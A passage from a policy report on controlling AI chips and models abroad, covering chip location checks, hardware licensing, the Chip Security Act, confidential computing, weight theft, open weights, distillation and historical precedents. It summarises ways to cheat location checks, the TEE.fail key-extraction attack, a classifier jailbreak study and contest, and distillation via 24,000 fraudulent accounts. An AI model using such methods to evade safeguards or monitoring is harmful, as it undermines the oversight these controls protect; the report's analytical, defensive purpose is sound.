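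The check also works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometers from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within 1.3 milliseconds to show that it is outside China. Indirect routes and network congestion can easily add more delay than that.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list several ways to cheat a location check. A smuggler could delay the chip's answers to hide its location, take control of a landmark, or use a fast private fiber line to make the chip seem closer. The private line works only if the regulator assumes that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds. If the regulator assumed 100 kilometers per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round-trip delay would place the chip within 500 kilometers, when it could be twice as far away. If the regulator instead assumes the full speed of light in fiber,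 the distance limit holds for any fiber line, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could still answer from another place.

Even an accurate response to a location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip in Johor can pass while a company in Hangzhou rents it. The check also can't find a chip that is in a shipping crate or in a data center with no internet connection. A missing response is a reason to investigate, but the chip may just be broken or switched off.

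For those cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A signed answer would also help inspectors on site, because a replica can't produce the real chip's signature. The replica servers in the Super Micro case had convincing serial-number stickers.

Location checks are cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The highest annual figure is about the price of 400 H200s at $30,000 each.

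### From tracking to control

Nvidia already has software that could support such checks. Its Fleet Intelligence program sends Nvidia data such as a chip's temperature, power use and workload. *Маячок в видеокарте* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia says it can only read data and can't switch a chip off. Nvidia hasn't disclosed exactly how it determines location, though it has said it can estimate a chip's position from network delays.

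Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the program mandatory for foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Antipov notes that Nvidia hasn't said when chips it has already sold must be enrolled. The program's signed proof of identity works only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, not the H100 or H200.

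| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed proof of a chip's identity | In use on recent Nvidia chips |
| Software that reports a chip's condition to Nvidia | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Location check based on network delay | Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100; Nvidia hasn't disclosed its own method |
| Usage license that expires | Proposed |
| Limit on linking chips into clusters | Proposed |
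| Secure reporting of workloads | Proposed, though some chips have security features that it would need |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). This is easier than tracking exported chips, because Alphabet runs the data centers and has no reason to evade its own tracking.

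A usage license would let a chip run at full speed only for a fixed period or number of operations. The owner would then need a new license, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. If licenses lasted 30 days, a stolen chip would stop working within 30 days of its last renewal, even if it never connected to the internet again. Shorter licenses would stop stolen chips sooner, but a failure of the licensing service would also stop lawful customers' chips sooner.

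*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) also proposes letting a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A group of 256 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 31 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old entry for model weights. The same group could still run most finished models, so the limit would restrict training far more than use. It would be less effective if developers got better at training across slow connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents.

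With secure workload reporting, a chip would record what it computes in a form its owner can't alter. Inspectors could then check whether a customer had trained a large model, ideally without seeing its data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this the most informative option but warns of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that inspectors can't trust.

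All three designs have to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to bypass the restriction. For example, the owner could try to reinstall older software that lacks the restriction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so new chips may be necessary.

In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a built-in restriction that made it run at about half speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the limit. A restriction meant to keep chips from a foreign military would face much more determined opponents.

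### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted the chip, using methods that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

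That definition covers software, hardware and "periodic on-site audits" of the buyer. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanism to require, so it could satisfy the Act without any electronic tracking. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence first. The Super Micro indictment supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to set out replicas.

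The Act would not require a kill switch, a means of disabling a chip remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the draft it examined barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft left a later study to consider the option of slowing chips down.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and cosponsored the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm Foster's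 account.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the Act, replies that the industry wants the method proven in worldwide use before anyone may require such use. That is a fair criticism, but the H100 prototype doesn't show that the method would work on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald think companies could introduce location checks in about a year, which fits the Act's deadline, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years.

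The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected that the Act's new requirement to give the government information would cost companies less than $214 million a year. That estimate excludes the cost of any security mechanisms required as a condition of an export license, because federal law doesn't count license conditions as mandates.

On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators released the final text of the annual defense bill, which includes the Chip Security Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Both chambers still had to vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip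 would have to verify the license before it could connect.

### The argument over remote shutdown

In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden ways around normal security) in the chip. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips but published no evidence that the H20 could report its location or shut down on command.

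Taipei Times (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor." That same week, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was exploring software or physical changes to chips to better track their location. China therefore had some reason to worry about future chips, even without evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

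Nvidia's security objection applies outside China too. If one company or government could switch off chips around the world, a thief who stole its signing key might be able to switch off those in hospitals, banks and American data centers. An accident could also cause great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Supporters of controls reply that a location check doesn't need a shutdown command, and Nvidia's own software is supposed to work without one. An expiring license doesn't need one either, because the chip stops when the license runs out. Designers could also require signatures from several organizations, so that stealing one key would not be enough. Supporters add that the chips already depend on Nvidia's keys, since they accept only internal software that Nvidia has signed.

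These replies largely answer the objection to location checks, as long as the manufacturer discloses how the checks work and outsiders can test them. They are less convincing for usage licenses. A thief with Nvidia's software key would normally still need access to each machine to install a harmful update, but an attack on a licensing service could stop every chip that was due for renewal. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the American government to keep renewing their licenses, and some would prefer a slower chip that didn't need one.

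### Cutting off a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can put filters around the model, limit how many requests each customer makes and cancel the password-like key that connects a customer's software to it. These controls run on the provider's servers, so customers can't remove them and the provider doesn't have to add a restriction to a machine that someone else owns.

Users can still try to trick the filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters for Anthropic's Claude with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden information about weapons. The attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computing. In a later public contest, four participants got past all eight levels of a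 similar system. A provider can fix such a weakness for every user at once, while a chipmaker has to get each owner to install an update.

A model provider can also cut off access much faster than a chipmaker can. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of the June 2026 order, whereas Nvidia could not switch off the chips that Megaspeed already had. Fleet Intelligence would not have changed that, because it only reads data. Even a chip with a 30-day license could keep running for up to a month after Nvidia decided to cut off its owner.

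The cutoff isn't perfect, because a banned user can return through a reseller or keep using answers it has already received.

### Running weights on someone else's hardware

A developer can keep some of this control when a customer wants the model in its own data center. The method, called confidential computing, uses a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read:

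1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form.
2. The customer's machine sends a signed report that identifies its hardware and software.
3. The developer checks the report and sends the decryption key to the protected part of the machine.
4. The machine decrypts and runs the weights there. The developer can make the key expire or refuse to issue a new one.

Companies already sell products that work this way. In April 2025 Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centers on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, with confidential computing to protect the models.

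The protection is weakest against the person who owns the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports, and showed that an attacker could then pretend that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. On AMD processors they extracted signing keys belonging to software running inside the protected part. Chipmakers generally don't promise to stop attackers who can open the machine, and a foreign data center operator can open it.

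If someone extracts or steals the unencrypted weights, the developer can no longer cut off their access, because the weights will run on ordinary chips that don't require a key. They also avoid the provider's filters, which are separate programs on the provider's servers, and have no account for the provider to close.

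## Controlling what can be copied

Every AI chip has to be made in a factory, but a company with one copy of a model's weights can make more copies itself. A chip control can therefore work even if some chips get through, while a single lapse can defeat a control on weights. Foreign developers can obtain a model's abilities by stealing the weights, downloading weights that someone has published, or training their own model on the original model's answers. Governments have tried to control copyable goods before, and they largely retreated from controls on encryption and hacking tools but briefly succeeded in withholding chip-design software.

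### The cost of a copy

The size of a model's weights is easy to calculate:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Information. At 8 bits each, it would take 6.2 hours. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases could have carried 80 copies of the one-terabyte model instead.

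A thief can also copy a chip's design, but only a few factories in the world could make an H200 from it. Model weights can be used without a factory, but running them takes chips with enough combined memory to hold them all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight can just hold the model. At $30,000 per chip, those eight cost $240,000. Training such a model takes thousands of chips and several months.

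Chip controls therefore limit how widely someone can use a copied model more than whether they can use it at all. A company with a hundred million customers would need many thousands of chips to serve them. An intelligence service searching a few hundred programs for flaws might need only a few servers. The roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia sold to China under license in its third quarter could run about 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, if all were H200s.

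Besides the weights, a thief needs the model's architecture, according to RAND (2024), a policy research organization. RAND notes that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and that a thief might be able to work it out from them. The thief also needs engineers who can spread the model across many chips and keep it running. A stolen copy receives no updates, so it falls behind as the developer releases better models.

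To build a successor, the thief would need the developer's methods as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. An engineer who changes jobs can therefore take abroad knowledge that a control on weights would not cover, though the deemed export rules may.

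### Theft

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies, and defined five levels of security for weights. Each level is named for the attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
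| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Leading developers don't say publicly which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Their safety policies give some indication. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not the most capable state agencies or sophisticated insiders. Google's February 2025 safety framework recommended security similar to level 2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 only for models that could automate AI research. A first draft of detailed requirements for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, did not appear until 2026.

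The main developers' published security goals did not include stopping a determined effort by China or Russia, the main targets of American export controls, to steal their model weights. The developers may have set higher goals since, and a company could be more secure than it says. But the government can't assume that unpublished weights are safe from theft by a foreign state.

The known leaks were much simpler than state espionage. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks apparently came from people who had lawful access, so a license check on the original recipient might not have prevented them.

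Each additional copy of a model's weights adds risk. As an invented example, suppose 20 data centers hold the weights, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, in one year and about 63 percent over five. The same failure rate would matter far less for chips, because a data center that lost its chips to smugglers would lose only its own.

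Export law does little to deter thieves, who are already committing other crimes. It can help by making security a condition of sending weights abroad, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. That rule's tightest data limits applied to connections fast enough to copy the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 0.5 megabits per second, 2,000 times slower than a gigabit line. Because text takes up so little space, a connection at that speed could still carry answers to about 300 users at once. The size of the weights helps defenders notice or slow a theft over a network, but it is no obstacle to someone with a hard drive.

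### Publishing the weights

The EAR's exclusion for published material, in section 734.7, generally applies to unclassified technology and software once the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Material can qualify by being made available on a public website, in a library or at an open conference. Harvard Law Review links the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

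Weights posted under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, easily fit the exclusion. The case for exclusion would be weaker if the developer made each user promise not to share the files, since that promise restricts further distribution. The developer would also have trouble enforcing the promise against thousands of users.

BIS could create an exception for the weights of dangerous models, as it has for some encryption software and gun files. An American developer would then need a license before posting them. Besides the First Amendment problem, the exception would do nothing about weights already online. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 percent obeyed an order to delete it, ten people would still have copies, and any of them could repost the model within hours.

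The developer can't repair those copies either. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, explains that a California bill vetoed in 2024 would have imposed duties that publishers of open weights could not meet, because they can't update released copies or enforce safeguards on them. It also mentions WormGPT, a tool criminals used to write malware and phishing emails. Its makers built it on GPT-J, an open model that a volunteer research group had published about two years earlier, in 2021.

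Users can remove a published model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How far open models trail

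The danger of publishing models depends partly on how capable they are. Several groups have estimated by how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers cyber abilities, while Epoch's other measurements combine many kinds of tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the AISI's findings.

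| Measured by | Period | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Most of 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
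| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ because the groups used different tests and models, so the table can't show whether the gap is closing overall. When two groups repeated their own measurements, Epoch found a slightly longer average lag in general ability, while the AISI found a narrower gap in cyber ability. Clark adds that open models do somewhat worse on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks, and the long simulations are more like a real intrusion.

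How Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends on the test. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and led a coding leaderboard. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on the kind of cyber tests that had worried the government in June. CAISI based its preliminary cyber score for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the score has a large margin of error.

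The Chinese company Z.ai published an open model, GLM-5.2, on June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this the market's reply in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, though the order may have affected its timing and marketing. On the AISI's narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. Foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore download a substitute about four months behind the closed models, and the US government could not recall the downloaded copies.

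### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, so the student can gain the teacher's abilities without a copy of its weights. The teacher's explanations are often more useful than its final answers, because the student can learn the steps from them.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect on a small version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained some copies on worked solutions from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one copy on questions with only their final answers.

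| Training | Grade-school math | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from a leading model | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

Worked solutions helped a lot with easy problems, but on hard ones they raised scores by at most five percentage points beyond the gain from final answers. The starting scores are low partly because an untrained base model often doesn't answer in the expected form. The experiment shows that answers from leading models can greatly improve a small student model, but not how much they would improve a large model that can already do grade-school math.

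Chinese researchers have described distilling US models in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one case, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. The documents show that distillation has become an ordinary industrial technique in China, but many of the projects were small and openly published.

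Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes much larger, secret campaigns. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: at least 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. When Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

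The campaigns collected little data compared with what developers use to train a model from scratch. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens. But developers use answers like these in the later stages of training, when a few hundred thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model reasons or writes code.

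### Finding traces in the finished model

A provider's records can show who asked the questions, but not how much the answers improved the rival's model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, examined the student instead. They compared a suspected student with an earlier version of the same model, using text written by each possible teacher:

score = average log-probability of the teacher's text under the suspected student − the same average under its earlier version

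A high score means the later version has become better at predicting how that teacher writes. The method identified the right teacher for nearly all of 19 models the researchers had trained themselves, and for seven public models whose teacher was known. Training on as few as 32 examples was detectable.

Deciding whether a developer had used any of the candidate teachers was harder. When the researchers set their threshold without examples from the true teacher, they were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method also needs the teacher's written reasoning. With only the final answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it never identified R1 as the teacher. American providers usually hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make distillation harder, so the test works worst on the teachers that matter most to the United States.

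When Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model both ranked near the top of the possible teachers. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and it would be weak evidence for penalizing a company. A chatbot's statements about its own origins are also weak evidence, because a model can pick up such phrases from the many chatbot conversations that people have posted online. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a Chinese study in which responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

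### The September 2026 advisory

The White House accused mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale distillation in an April 2026 memo, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarize the allegations:

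| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025 with 18 American models, including Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and other training data from Claude |
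| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

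The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say the government directed them. They also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses. They recommended, among other things, that providers secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

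None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek had addressed part of the issue a year earlier, when it published a peer-reviewed paper about R1 in *Nature*. The company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its web training data could have contained text generated by those models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on September 9 that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", in Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to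 self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that her reply didn't address the allegations against individual companies.

The ministry is right that the technique is common and generally lawful. But Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers for training competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, while most Chinese models that American companies distill have published weights, often under licenses that allow distillation. The complaint is therefore about false accounts and broken contracts. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who says American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

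### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it using Fable 5, which was available from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so it had less than three weeks to collect answers and train on them. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to train one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may have learned more from the older models that the agencies list.

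Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the leaderboard that K3 topped, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* concludes that distillation from Claude clearly played a part but was "nothing close to the whole story". It notes that K3's general ability was about what one would expect given its unusual size and the trend in Chinese models.

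The public evidence supports this middle position. Distillation can quickly teach a model particular skills, but the model still needs expensive general training first. To find out how much the answers contributed, a developer would have to compare the same model trained with and without them. No Chinese company has published such a comparison for a leading model.

Critics of chip controls cite the success of Chinese models as proof that the controls failed. Anthropic replies that this success depends significantly on abilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic sells such models and supports the controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But training a student model does require chips, and its developer has to collect new answers whenever a better teacher appears, so distillation leaves the developer dependent on the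 teacher in a way that stolen weights don't.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States once tried to stop the spread of software that anyone could copy. It treated strong encryption programs as munitions, which could not be exported without a license from the State Department. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Other people put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal officials investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported it, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

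The law restricted PGP as a file but not in print, so its supporters published the source code as books, which bookshops could legally sell. Volunteers in Europe bought the books, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Companies still had to obey the rules. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption keys in the United States and a version with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key by trying possible values for eight days on about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. The weaker encryption gave foreign customers a reason to buy from non-American companies, and in a 1999 survey George Washington University researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

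Court challenges added to the pressure on encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code, sued in 1995 and won, first in the trial court and then before the appeals panel. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, let companies export consumer encryption products of any key length to most countries after a technical review. It also let people post source code online if they notified the government. That April, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

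The controls did slow the use of strong encryption in ordinary commercial products, which helped intelligence agencies. They also unintentionally created a lasting security vulnerability. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which the software still supported 15 years after the rules had changed.

### Intrusion software

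In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control products used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", programs that defeat a device's defenses. The countries were mainly concerned about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

BIS proposed its version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Security researchers use similar tools to test networks and send one another working attack code to prove that a flaw exists. A company with engineers in five countries might have needed several licenses to discuss a flaw in its own product. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

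In 2017 the member countries exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021, with a license exception for most security work. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

This was a retreat to a narrower control, which may still be useful. But in November 2021 BIS restricted the Israeli spyware company NSO Group by adding it to the Entity List. BIS only had to identify a company whose customers had used its products against journalists and activists, not decide which attack code was legitimate.

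### Chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation programs to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip and check the design before a factory makes it. The American companies Cadence and Synopsys and the American-based software unit of Germany's Siemens together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for these programs in 2025.

In August 2022 BIS began to require licenses for software used to design a new type of transistor. On May 23, 2025 it went much further and told suppliers by letter that they needed a license to sell chip-design software to customers in China. Synopsys stopped sales there and withdrew its financial forecast. BIS lifted the requirement on July 2 as part of a trade agreement that also involved Chinese exports of rare earths. The suppliers then restored their customers' access.

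This software is as easy to copy as PGP, but most versions check for a valid license key, which expires. Customers also need technical support and regular updates, because each new manufacturing process has its own design rules. A company can keep using an old or pirated version, but it will have trouble designing chips for the newest factories.

The 2025 restriction showed that suppliers could quickly cut off new software versions, support and keys, and that China cared enough about the restriction to make it useful in trade talks. It didn't last long enough to show whether Chinese companies could have managed without the software for several years.

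Keys only keep design tools from a forbidden customer if the supplier cooperates. Cadence could have used its keys to cut off China's National University of Defense Technology, but it admitted supplying the university with design tools between 2015 and 2021. BIS had put the university on the Entity List because its supercomputers were believed to support nuclear weapons work. The university ordered under another name, and employees at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million in total, after credits between the criminal case and BIS's $95 million civil penalty.

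### Which precedent fits which model

The way a developer distributes a model determines which of these cases it resembles.

| Form of model | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | PGP | A large model needs expensive chips, while PGP ran on a home computer |
| Unpublished weights sent to a foreign company | Encryption software sold without a license key | Few companies can afford to train a replacement |
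| Encrypted weights that need the developer's key | Chip-design software | Someone who extracts the weights needs no further keys |
| Hosted model | Chip-design software | The customer never has a copy |
| A model's help with hacking | Intrusion software | The provider can see and refuse each request |

The most important similarity between published weights and PGP is that the government can't retrieve either. But a few good programmers could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Requiring a license before publication could therefore delay foreign access to an American model for longer than the encryption rules could delay access to an algorithm, provided that nobody else published an equivalent model.

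The provider of a hosted model has more control than Cadence had, because a banned customer has no old version to keep using. But the advantage may not last as long, since Chinese companies have spent many years trying to replace American design software, while open models trail hosted ones by months. A customer can also use a hosted model to help train a rival model, a practice called distillation. This has no close counterpart among these cases, since using a design program doesn't teach a customer to write another.

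The intrusion-software dispute shows how controls on dangerous answers could go wrong. A rule broad enough to stop attackers will also stop the people who fix flaws, and regulators took eight years to write a rule that separates the two. A provider can distinguish them better than an exporter can, because it sees the request and can ask for the user's credentials. BIS would do better to set goals for providers and penalize known bad customers, as it did with NSO Group, than to list forbidden kinds of code.

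### What a delay is worth

A control on copying often only delays the spread of an ability. Graylin and Rosenwasser think delay is a poor reason for a control. They argue that denying China access pushed it to build cheaper models and give them away, and that the gap narrowed during three years of chip restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, and distillation, smuggling and better engineering also helped narrow it.

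A delay is worthwhile if defenders can use the time. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, a six-month delay is long enough for the supplier to find many of the same flaws and for hospitals to install the fixes. The same delay would be less useful against a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because vaccines and outbreak monitoring usually take years to develop.

Defenders also need the model during the delay. The June 2026 order kept it from possible attackers, but also from foreign software companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. A staged release makes better use of the delay by giving selected defenders access first.

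The length of a delay is hard to plan because it depends on when someone else catches up. K3, for example, arrived about half a year before analysts had expected a comparable model. The government could deal with this by regularly testing open models for the dangerous ability and lifting the control once one of them has it. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights would have risen in a similar way, but based on general benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. If that lag holds, open models will match the closed models of June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, in about December 2026 or January 2027. A license requirement for Mythos 5 would then deny foreign attackers little that they couldn't get by downloading an open model.

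## Suppliers outside the controls

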